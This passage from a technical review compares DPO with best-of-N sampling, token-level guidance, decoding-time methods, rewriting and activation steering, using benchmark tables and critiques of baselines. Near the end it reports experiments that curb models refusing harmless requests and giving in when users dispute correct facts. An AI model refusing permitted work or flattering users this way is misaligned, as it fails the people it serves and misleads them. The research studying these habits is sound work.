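BOND also works in rounds, because distilling a large N directly would require many samples per prompt. If a model has learned to match best-of-4 sampling from the original model, choosing the best of four of its samples is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original, and a third round gives best-of-64. Three perfect rounds would need 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. In practice, BOND selects from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so the effect of selection compounds more gradually. Sessa and colleagues report that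 BOND improved Google's Gemma models more than other RLHF algorithms did on several benchmarks.

Without a brake, this process would end with the model giving only its highest-scoring answers. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, analyze a version that blends three distributions after each round:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\big(\pi_t^{(n)}\big)^{a_1}\;\pi_t^{\,a_2}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-a_1-a_2}$$

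Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi_t^{(n)}$ is best-of-n sampling from it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, included to keep the result close to it. They prove that with suitable exponents the rounds converge to the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each rewarded for beating the other while staying close to the reference. Their own method, WIND, solves a simpler version of the game and needs only two answers per prompt to estimate a win rate.

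The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts per round, and compared the method with a variant of BOND and with SPPO. SPPO also trains a model to beat its own earlier version, but estimates win rates from more samples. The table gives average scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND variant | 7.86 | 7.85 | 7.78 |
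| SPPO | 8.03 | 7.94 | 7.91 |
| WIND | 7.99 | 8.06 | 8.20 |

Further rounds did not help the BOND variant here. A small preference model chose the training answers while GPT-4 did the grading, so the later rounds may have been fitting the preference model's errors, though nobody tested that explanation. The differences are at most 0.4 points, and the table omits the untrained model, so it does not show how much any method improved it. On grade-school math, the BOND variant solved 76.1% of problems after both the first and third rounds, while WIND rose from 75.8% to 77.2%.

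Distillation keeps most of the win rate without drawing N samples for each user, but a developer can no longer choose a larger N for a hard request. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that when preferences change, best-of-N needs only an updated reward model, whereas a distilled model needs retraining. Best-of-N also scores its candidate answers before returning one, even on unfamiliar prompts, while a distilled model has to generalize from its training prompts.

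### Over-optimization as N grows

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments also covered best-of-N. The true reward again rose and then fell, along a curve slightly different from the one for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

This curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak.

The performance of best-of-N can start to decline at quite small values of N. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16.

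Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline past the peak should be slow. If Gao and colleagues' curve peaked at N = 16, best-of-N would still have 80% of its peak gain at N = 128 and would lose all of it at around N = 4,200. At values of N practical for every request, drawing too many samples would then waste computation more than it would damage answers. Computation per answer doesn't limit overtraining in the same way, because a model trained far past its peak needs no more of it to answer a request.

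Better reward models delay the decline in best-of-N's performance. In Huang and colleagues' 2025 math experiments, best-of-N reduced accuracy with a smaller reward model but improved it with a larger one. The stronger reward models of 2025 and 2026 may behave differently in open-ended chat, where no single answer is correct and judges choose by preference.

A developer can also make the selection more cautious. Regularized best-of-N, which Ichihara and colleagues study, subtracts a penalty from each sample's score. In one version the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single chosen answer, this amounts to picking the sample with the highest value of

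$$r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

so an answer that the reference model would rarely write needs a higher reward to win. A second version penalizes answers whose meaning is far from that of the other samples. Long answers have low probabilities, so the first version is partly a penalty on length. Ichihara and colleagues also tried penalizing length directly, and this much simpler rule performed as well as the earlier methods or better.

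A reward model's accuracy matters more for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can be worse for RLHF than a less accurate one. If a reward model scores the better of two answers 0.501 and the other 0.500, best-of-N picks the better one every time, but reinforcement learning has almost no difference to learn from. Using the same reward model for both methods therefore does not guarantee a neutral comparison. DPO with pairs labeled by a reward model is closer to best-of-N in this respect, because the labels record only which answer scored higher.

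### Best-of-N on top of DPO

Developers can use DPO and best-of-N together. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that best-of-N can be added to almost any model and works naturally with one trained by DPO.

With a perfect reward model, the gains from DPO and best-of-N sampling would compound, as they do in repeated distillation. Suppose a DPO model beats the SFT model 80% of the time and its answers are distributed like best-of-4 samples from the SFT model. Best-of-8 sampling from the DPO model would then be equivalent to best-of-32 sampling from the SFT model. It would beat the DPO model's single answers 89% of the time, but the win rate against the SFT model would rise only from 80% to 97%. Measuring against the SFT model would therefore make the gain from best-of-8 sampling look much smaller than it is.

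Real gains from applying best-of-N sampling to a DPO model should be lower. A reward model trained on the same pairs as the DPO model is likely to share some of its mistakes, such as a bias toward long answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer would then reinforce them. The DPO model's samples also differ from the text on which the reward model is most reliable. If DPO has made the answers more alike, there is also less variation to select from.

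Many papers use best-of-N only to select training data for DPO. Their results measure the quality of the trained model when it generates a single response. In *RS-DPO* (2024), for example, a reward model scores samples from an SFT model to form DPO pairs. The resulting DPO models did better than those fine-tuned on the top-scoring samples, and better than PPO even with a reward model trained on less data. The weaker reward model hurt PPO more than RS-DPO.

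Two of these studies offer hints about how much best-of-N sampling can still help after DPO. *BEACON* (2025) presents a method that decides after each new sample whether to draw another, up to a maximum of 16. When the researchers used it to build preference pairs for several rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it tended to stop earlier in later rounds. This would be expected if DPO narrows the range of rewards among a model's answers, although other explanations are possible.

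*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on pairs whose preferred answer was the best of the model's own samples. The researchers then sampled from the trained model, selected the best answers again and ran a second round of DPO. The model from the second round beat the model from the first in only 52.1% of comparisons. Giving users the selected samples directly might have helped more, since a model trained on selected samples recovers only part of their advantage.

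## Experiments comparing DPO with token-by-token guidance

Token-by-token guidance steers the model as it writes, so it can produce answers that would almost never appear among the N finished samples that best-of-N sampling chooses from. Early guidance methods performed clearly worse than DPO in direct comparisons. GenARM, from 2024, performed about as well as DPO, and newer methods that take their guidance from a DPO model have done better than ordinary use of that model. However, few of these studies tuned their DPO baselines.

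### Scoring an unfinished answer

The tilted distribution that RLHF and DPO aim for also determines how likely each next token should be. If *s* is the prompt plus the answer so far, the probability of token *v* should be

$$\pi^*(v\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer after *v*. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely and β is 1. After one of them, every completion has a reward of 1. After the other, one completion in ten has a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. The averages are 2.72 and 2.91, so the riskier token should get a probability of 52%, even though its average reward is only 0.3. Guidance at later tokens can still steer toward the good completion. A guide that used the plain average reward would give the riskier token only 33%.

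There are far too many completions to compute this average exactly, and guidance methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model. It takes the ten most likely next tokens, adds each one to the unfinished answer and scores the result. It then picks the token with the highest total, which is the language model's score plus *w* times the reward. If two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, then at *w* = 1.5 their totals are −0.2 and 0, so ARGS picks the less likely token.

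The reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for half a sentence may mean little. For example, a reply to the panicking user that begins "You will probably forget some of your words" sounds cruel until it continues "and nobody will notice". Khanov and colleagues found that as *w* increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and that a large *w* made the text less coherent.

Transfer-Q has the model complete the answer for each of ten candidate tokens, then scores the completed answers, which makes it much slower. CARDS, another method from 2024, uses the reward model to choose among short segments that each express a unit of meaning.

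GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains a reward model specifically to score tokens. This guide is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and its log-probabilities serve as rewards:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training uses the usual loss on preference pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's total above the rejected one's. To write an answer, GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities at each token and rescales them to sum to one:

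$$\pi(v\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s)\;\pi_r(v\mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the guide gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. With β = 2, the guide has less influence, and the probabilities are 0.43 and 0.57.

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities loses no generality, much as the DPO paper did for its implicit reward. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, GenARM's reward doesn't contain the reference model, so one reward model can steer several base models, as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

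The proof concerns the probabilities of whole answers, which rescaling at every token only approximates. For example, suppose an answer has two tokens and both models assign equal probability to A and B as the first. After A, the base model gives the two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the guide gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both models give 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying whole-answer probabilities would make A the first token 18% of the time, because the models disagree about what follows it. GenARM chooses A 50% of the time, because it uses only the first-token probabilities at that step, and those are equal.

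### GenARM's test against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared four guidance methods with one DPO model. They started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on the preferred replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Each method answered 300 prompts, with at most 128 tokens per answer, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Transfer-Q looked only 20 tokens ahead to save time, so its reward model still scored mostly unfinished answers.

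| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% |

With 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error is nearly 6 points, so the test does not show a difference between GenARM and DPO. The other three methods lost by more than the margin. Xu and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty, ±0.35, for the 51.4%. Their percentages are consistent with 900 judgments, which suggests three passes over the same 300 prompts. If so, the ±0.35 probably measures variation between passes, not how much the result would change with other prompts.

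The DPO model was trained with a single β of 0.1 and a single learning rate, with no reported search for better values. The two methods also had different target distributions. GenARM's guide was trained with a β of 0.05, and with the exponent of 1 used for generation, its target is the same as DPO's would be at β = 0.05. GenARM's KL penalty was therefore half as strong as DPO's. Either method might have done better with a different penalty strength.

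The guide may also have changed the answers in a way unrelated to preferences. It started as a copy of the SFT model. Before any training, it would square that model's probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. This has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. Running GenARM with an untrained guide would show how much of its improvement over the SFT model comes from this effect.

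The ARGS paper is much more favorable to ARGS. Khanov and colleagues compared it with PPO and DPO on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using preferences from Reddit. ARGS earned an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. But the reward model that scored the outputs had also guided ARGS at every token. PPO had trained against the same model, while DPO had never used it.

The DPO run looks poor. Its answers scored 0.096 for diversity, compared with 0.322 for ARGS, on a scale where 1 means that no phrase repeats. Khanov and colleagues chose the settings for ARGS by its average reward on validation data, but the main text describes no such search for DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, ARGS won or tied 64% of comparisons with ordinary greedy decoding of LLaMA-7B, but only 54% with top-*k* sampling, which draws from the *k* most likely tokens. These figures count ties as wins, so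 ARGS may have no advantage over sampling.

### Small guides for large models

Guidance would be most useful for models that are too large for their users to fine-tune. Xu and colleagues tested this with the released SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one 7-billion-parameter guide on UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train the DPO versions, and used it to steer the SFT model of each size.

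This is a better test of DPO than the LLaMA experiment because the released models came from a team that was trying to make DPO work. Xu and colleagues did no tuning of their own. At 70 billion parameters, both the SFT and DPO models were compressed by storing their weights less precisely.

Each method's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts were compared with those of the 7-billion-parameter SFT model. GenARM had a higher win rate than DPO at 7 billion parameters and a nearly equal one at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's gain over the SFT model of that size. For example, if the SFT model had a win rate of 60% and the DPO model 80%, a 70% recovery would mean 74%. In direct comparisons, GenARM beat DPO at the two smaller sizes and lost narrowly at the largest.

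The share of DPO's gain that GenARM recovers depends on which model's answers it is compared with. Against GPT-4's answers, GenARM recovered over 60% of the 70-billion-parameter DPO model's gain in length-controlled win rate and 50% in ordinary win rate. That is still substantial for a guide a tenth the size of the model it steers. The base model supplies the knowledge and fluent text, and the guide only has to rank plausible next words. Even so, the gap at 70 billion parameters suggests that a small guide misses some of what people like in a stronger model's answers.

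Best-of-16 sampling with a 7-billion-parameter reward model lost to GenARM in direct comparisons at every size, by both ordinary and length-controlled win rate. Against GPT-4, it had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and the 70-billion-parameter DPO model, but GenARM still had a higher ordinary win rate. Xu and colleagues attribute the length-controlled result to best-of-16's short answers, which the length adjustment favors. The researchers had generated all the answers in advance, so the comparisons differed only in which answers were paired.

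AlpacaEval also showed that ARGS is weak on longer answers. It produced gibberish at *w* = 1.5, the setting from the LLaMA experiment, so Xu and colleagues used 0.4, the largest value they found that avoided this. Errors can build up because the reward model's score for an unfinished answer influences each token, and that token then becomes part of the text the model scores next.

### Guidance from a DPO model

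A DPO model already contains a token-level guide. Its implicit reward is a log-ratio between two language models, and it splits into one term per token:

$$A(v\mid s)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v\mid s)}$$

Emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2024, transfers alignment from one model to another by adding *A*, computed from an aligned model and its reference model, to the log-probabilities of a third, unaligned model. Suppose a large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a small SFT model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the DPO version of the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The ratios of the DPO model's probabilities to the SFT model's are 0.5 and 1.33, so the large model's probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64 after normalization. GenARM's rule with the same 0.2 and 0.8 gave 0.27 and 0.73. Emulated fine-tuning changes the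 large model's probabilities less because it applies only the change made by DPO, and the small SFT model already gave the second token a higher probability.

Decoding-time realignment, also from 2024, steers a single SFT model with its own DPO version and lets the developer choose the strength λ:

$$\log\pi_\lambda(v\mid s)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v\mid s)+\lambda A(v\mid s)+\text{constant}$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the SFT model, and λ = 1 gives the DPO model. For whole answers, multiplying the log-ratio by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ, so a DPO model trained at β = 0.1 can approximate one trained at 0.05 (λ = 2) or 0.2 (λ = 0.5). This lets a developer try several KL penalties after one training run.

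Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, go further and choose each token by the log-ratio alone. They argue that even an ideal DPO model can give a worse answer a higher probability if the SFT model already gave that answer a high enough probability. In the earlier three-answer example of the tilted distribution, with β = 5, answer A has a reward of 0 and a probability of 43%, while answer C has a reward of 2 and a probability of 26%. Choosing the most likely answer would return A, whereas choosing the answer with the largest ratio of this probability to its reference probability would return C.

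This rule produces nonsense when applied to every token in the vocabulary, because a tiny increase in a very unlikely token's probability can give it an enormous ratio. Alignment-aware decoding therefore considers only tokens whose DPO probability is at least a tenth of that of the most likely token. Suppose the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and the SFT model gives them 0.55, 0.10 and 0.001. The ratios are 0.9, 3 and 40. The third token falls below the cutoff of 0.05, so the method picks the second, while ordinary greedy decoding from the DPO model would pick the first.

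Berdoz and colleagues tested alignment-aware decoding on six preference datasets with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the DPO models on a tenth of the training data. A stronger reward model, trained on all the data or taken from other researchers, scored the answers. In the main experiments, which used LoRA, alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Its answers beat the DPO model's greedy answers between 60% and 99% of the time.

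The DPO baseline was weak, though. On the Anthropic data, LoRA training raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average reward only from −1.89 to −1.83. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.18, well above the −0.97 that alignment-aware decoding reached with the LoRA model. For this model, stronger training reduced alignment-aware decoding's lead over greedy DPO on every dataset.

| Dataset | Win rate over greedy DPO, LoRA training | Win rate over greedy DPO, full fine-tuning |
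|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 86% | 70% |
| Argilla | 86% | 79% |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 88% | 73% |
| Anthropic | 61% | 54% |
| Skywork | 72% | 61% |
| Nectar | 98% | 89% |

Berdoz and colleagues expected this, since full fine-tuning puts more of the preference signal into the weights and leaves less for decoding to extract. The DPO models probably also had too strong a KL penalty. All the main experiments used β = 0.1, but in a comparison on the Argilla data, the smallest value tried, 0.05, worked best. Berdoz and colleagues also ran a version of emulated fine-tuning that steers the SFT model at strength 4, which roughly imitates DPO at β = 0.025. In the LoRA experiments, this version also scored higher than greedy DPO in all 24 combinations. Training DPO with a smaller β might have produced some of the same gain without a second model at inference.

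Evaluation with a reward model also favors alignment-aware decoding, which ignores DPO's KL penalty except through its cutoff. In some cases, the gains were smaller with other judges. With the smallest Qwen model trained on Nectar data, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy DPO in 84% of comparisons scored by the reward model but only 44% of those judged by GPT-4.

Forty people also compared answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork data. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time, compared with 72% by the reward model's scores. The study's 502 judgments covered at least four pairings, an average of at most about 125 each. At that size the margin of error is nearly 9 points at best, so the lead over DPO is uncertain. People ranked greedy DPO above both emulated fine-tuning and best-of-2 sampling from the DPO model, but it ranked below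 both on reward model scores.

The strongest evidence for alignment-aware decoding comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers released fully fine-tuned DPO versions. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the method beat greedy DPO in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. It beat the version of emulated fine-tuning in 58.1% and 55.8%. So using the SFT model during decoding can improve the answers of even a DPO model that others trained for release, at least as GPT-4 Turbo judges them. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed. Berdoz and colleagues explain that PPO does not preserve the probability gap between the SFT and trained models that their method relies on.

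Developers can also train the improvement into the weights. Berdoz and colleagues used alignment-aware decoding to write new preferred answers, sampled the rejected answers from the DPO model, and ran DPO on the pairs. On UltraFeedback, the retrained model's greedy answers beat the original DPO model's between 58% and 62% of the time, depending on the starting model. After a second round, they won only 50% of the time, so the gain had disappeared. On Argilla, the second round left the model clearly worse than the original.

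### Adjusting helpfulness and harmlessness

A DPO model has one balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, set by its training pairs. With guidance, a developer can change the balance for each request. GenARM does this by training a separate guide for each quality and multiplying their probabilities:

$$\pi(v\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s)\;\pi_{\text{help}}(v\mid s)^{a}\;\pi_{\text{harm}}(v\mid s)^{b}$$

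Here $\pi_{\text{harm}}$ is the guide trained for harmlessness. Suppose a user makes a risky request, and the base model assigns probability 0.6 to an opening that complies and 0.4 to one that declines. The helpfulness guide assigns them 0.7 and 0.3, and the harmlessness guide 0.1 and 0.9. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the combined probability of the complying opening is 78%. With both exponents at 0.83, it is 33%.

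Xu and colleagues trained two such guides from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They compared GenARM with Rewarded Soups, which here meant training one DPO model for each quality and averaging the two models' weights in different proportions. GPT-4 judged the responses to 500 prompts, and GenARM offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. It also performed comparably to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which must train a new model for each balance.

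Xu and colleagues used fixed settings for both DPO models, with a β of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness, and report no hyperparameter search. They also combined the models by averaging their weights and did not test an alternative, which is to use the models' log-ratios as two guides, as in emulated fine-tuning.

In one example, models were asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A DPO model trained for helpfulness gave instructions, and one trained for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account instead. The same 7-billion-parameter guides also steered a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model toward either quality, but Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train baselines of that size.

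### Later ways of training a guide

*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains a guide on preferences without first fitting a reward model. At any point in an answer, the frozen model's greedy completion is the text it would write by always choosing the most likely token. PITA trains a small model to estimate how often a random completion would beat the greedy one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that chance into a reward advantage. If completions after one token win 80% of the time and completions after another win 50%, the advantages are 1.39 and 0, so with β = 1 the guide multiplies the first token's probability relative to the second by four. PITA uses the average chance of winning as a simplification of the exact average over completions.

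On grade-school math, a guide with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 77.1%. A related method called Q#, which had access to the correct answers, reached 78.4%. When Q# used a reward model fitted to preferences instead, its accuracy fell to 67.2%, below the unguided model's 69.1%.

DPO is a baseline only in an artificial path-finding task. The model receives a list of connections in a graph with several paths leading out from a center, and must write the path to a given endpoint. After the first step, each next node is easy to find from the list. A GPT-2 model trained by ordinary next-token prediction learns to guess the first step and follow that path, so with five paths it is right about a fifth of the time.

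| Method | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 3 paths, length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 49.9% | 19.8% | 33.2% |
| DPO | 37.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RPO, a variant of DPO | 49.7% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| PITA | 99.97% | 99.70% | 99.93% |

DPO made the model perform worse than it did with no further training. Bobbili and colleagues attribute this to policy collapse, in which the model assigns almost no probability to the right answers. It looks like an extreme case of likelihood displacement, in pairs that contrast the correct path with the model's shortcut. Training lasted ten epochs, which gave displacement plenty of time to develop, and used a single learning rate with no reported search. RPO avoided the collapse but did no better than guessing. The task shows that a guide can correct an error that these training runs could not, but it is weak evidence about open-ended answers,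 where no single path is right.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* addresses another flaw in earlier guides. A common training method sets the guide's target value at every token to the finished answer's reward. For a four-token answer with a reward of 1, the targets would be 1, 1, 1 and 1, even if only one token made the answer good. The paper's loss requires only that the values average 1, so the guide could learn 0.2, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.0.

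With guidance at every token, this method and the older ones gave very different results on Qwen3-1.7B. A reward model not used for guidance scored answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and the average was 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS, −2.94 with Transfer-Q and 5.53 with the new guide. On requests for harmful content, ARGS and Transfer-Q improved on the unguided model, but the new guide improved on it far more. The older methods' poor results against DPO therefore reflect their guides more than token-by-token guidance in general.

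The method intervenes at uncertain tokens, which it identifies using the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. Entropy worked better for choosing where to intervene than the token's position in the answer or the model's attention patterns. Similarly, Berdoz and colleagues combined alignment-aware decoding with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, and found that results worsened as the number of partial answers grew, unless the method left alone the tokens the model was sure about.

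With steering on as few as 20% of tokens, some Qwen3 base models matched or beat Qwen's own instruct versions. Those versions are strong baselines because they had extensive post-training, but the result does not isolate how guidance compares with DPO.

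## Experiments comparing fine-tuning with prompting, rewriting and activation steering

Prompting, rewriting and activation steering need no reward score for each token, and each has beaten a fine-tuned model in at least one experiment. Prompting did so with a strong pretrained model, rewriting with a rewriter that was probably better than the model it corrected, and steering when the aim was to fix one narrow habit. Steering a model that had not been fine-tuned gave it almost no help with harder math problems.

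### Examples in the prompt

A pretrained model continues text, so including a few sample questions with good answers in the prompt can get it to answer a new question too. For the user panicking about a presentation, the prompt might contain three other requests, each followed by a considerate reply, and then the user's message. Another considerate reply is then a likely continuation.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested this idea, under the name URIAL, with one, three or eight examples, which took up 543, 1,011 and 2,026 tokens respectively. With these examples, the pretrained Mistral-7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the official SFT version. It also scored higher on every aspect of quality measured. The paper concludes that SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed if the pretrained model is good.

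The comparison depends on the SFT model as much as on the prompt. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct denied that Facebook had changed its name, and the paper suggests that the model may have overfitted its SFT examples and lost knowledge from pretraining. Better SFT data might have prevented this. For conversations, URIAL adds the earlier exchanges to the prompt as further examples. This is simple, but a poor early reply then becomes an example for later ones.

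Changing the prompt can also make answers worse. Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) rewrites the user's request before the main model receives it. *DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared BPO with DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, BPO cut the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 from 45.0% to 29.4%, while DPO raised it to 50.6%. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, BPO lowered the score for the second reply from 6.96 to 6.16, and DPO left it unchanged. These results are only weak evidence about URIAL, because BPO rewrites requests to an already fine-tuned model, whereas URIAL uses examples in place of fine-tuning.

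### Rewriting a finished draft

A model that revises its own drafts might criticize a blunt reply to a panicking user for ignoring their distress, then write a warmer one. A developer can also train a second model to do the rewriting. The second model needs only the draft's text, so it can correct the output of commercial models whose weights aren't public.

DIFFPO trains a rewriter of this kind. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues collected answers from six models and used a reward model to choose the best. The rewriter learned to turn any of the other five into that answer. In each pass, it proposes a token for every position at once, based on the tokens before that position in the previous version, and it repeats this until the text stops changing. In the paper's illustration, three passes replace eleven token-by-token steps.

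The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with answers limited to 256 tokens. The sizes after "DIFFPO" are those of the rewriter. The DPO and SimPO models came from other researchers.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 22.1% | 36.8% | 45.0% | 51.6% |
| DPO | 29.8% | 47.2% | 50.6% | not run |
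| SimPO | 32.3% | 52.6% | 48.8% | not run |
| Best-of-4 | 35.1% | 45.1% | 50.4% | 54.9% |
| Aligner, an earlier rewriter | 20.4% | 32.5% | 42.2% | 45.1% |
| DIFFPO, 2B | not run | not run | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| DIFFPO, 8B | 36.2% | 36.4% | not run | not run |
| DIFFPO, 9B | 49.7% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 55.1% |

The 9B rewriter beat DPO and SimPO in every comparison of the three, including on two Mistral models. On the 14B Qwen model, which had no DPO baseline, it matched best-of-4 sampling.

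These scores seem to depend mostly on the rewriter. The 8B rewriter started as Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scores 36.8% on its own, and its rewrites of drafts from four models scored between 34% and 36%. The 2B rewriter raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 16% to 39%, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models in the table, contrary to the paper's claim of improvement across base models. The 9B rewriter's versions of drafts from every model scored between 49% and 60%, although the originals ranged from 16% to 55%.

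The 9B rewriter started as Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. The paper's tables don't include the natural control, in which Gemma answers the prompts itself. The result may therefore mean little more than that Gemma 2 9B gives better short answers than Llama 3 8B does after DPO.

If the rewriter replaces most of the draft, it should also remove most of the improvement from DPO. DPO raised the SFT Llama model's win rate by 7.8 points before rewriting and 4.6 points after. For the Instruct model, the gain fell from 10.4 points to 2.7.

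Rewriters did worse later in a conversation. On MT-Bench, the 9B rewriter raised Llama 3 70B's first-reply score from 7.41 to 8.23 but lowered its second-reply score from 7.59 to 7.28. Aligner cut the 7B Qwen model's second-reply score from 6.96 to 3.76. A rewriter trained on single exchanges may fail to account for what the user said earlier, though Chen and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

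### Adding a direction to the activations

A model's activations at one layer and one token form a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers. To build a steering direction, researchers record hidden states for completions that show a behavior and for completions that don't, then subtract one average from the other. During generation they add the resulting vector *v* to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

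$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength. This version is called contrastive activation addition (CAA), and it adds the same vector whatever the prompt.

HeadEdit, a method that He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, introduced, acts on the final hidden state, just before the model converts it into a score for each possible next token. From pairs of good and bad completions, it finds the few directions in which the differences between the two vary most. It then rescales the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions, which the matrix *V* contains:

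$$h' = h - \alpha V V^{\top} h$$

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and *V* contains only the first axis. A token that starts a tool call has the vector (1, 0), and one that starts a direct answer has (0, 0.7). Taking the dot product of each token's vector and the hidden state gives scores of 3 and 2.8, so the model calls the tool. With α = 0.5, the hidden state becomes (1.5, 4), the scores become 1.5 and 2.8, and the model answers directly. The size of the correction depends on the hidden state, so it varies by prompt.

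He et al. tried to correct three habits in models that had already been through alignment training: calling tools unnecessarily, refusing harmless requests, and giving in when a user disputes a correct fact. They trained DPO models on the same pairs, using LoRA. The table gives accuracy. For tool use, accuracy also counts making necessary calls, and for refusals, it also counts refusing unsafe requests.

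| Habit and model | Unmodified | HeadEdit | DPO | DPO and HeadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen3 4B | 57.0% | 66.1% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| Tool use, Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 54.9% | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Tool use, Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2% | 67.0% | 61.6% | 68.7% |
| Refusals, Qwen3 4B | 60.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Refusals, Gemma 3 4B | 65.7% | 70.3% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Refusals, Llama 3.2 3B | 85.1% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 85.7% |
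| Disputed facts, Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 47.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Disputed facts, Gemma 3 4B | 25.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| Disputed facts, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7% | 49.4% | 61.0% | 58.5% |

HeadEdit was more accurate than DPO in five of the nine cases, including every comparison on tool use, and less accurate in four, including every comparison on disputed facts. Some of these differences are tiny. The percentages for disputed facts are consistent with a test of about 160 questions, in which case DPO's lead on Gemma would be one answer. CAA beat DPO in two cases, tied in one and lost in six.

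DPO overcorrected Llama's refusals. It raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 90.8% to 99.5%, but it also raised the share of unsafe requests answered from 31.8% to 58.5%. The model had apparently learned to refuse less in general. DPO might have been stronger with full fine-tuning than with the LoRA used here, as it was in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments.

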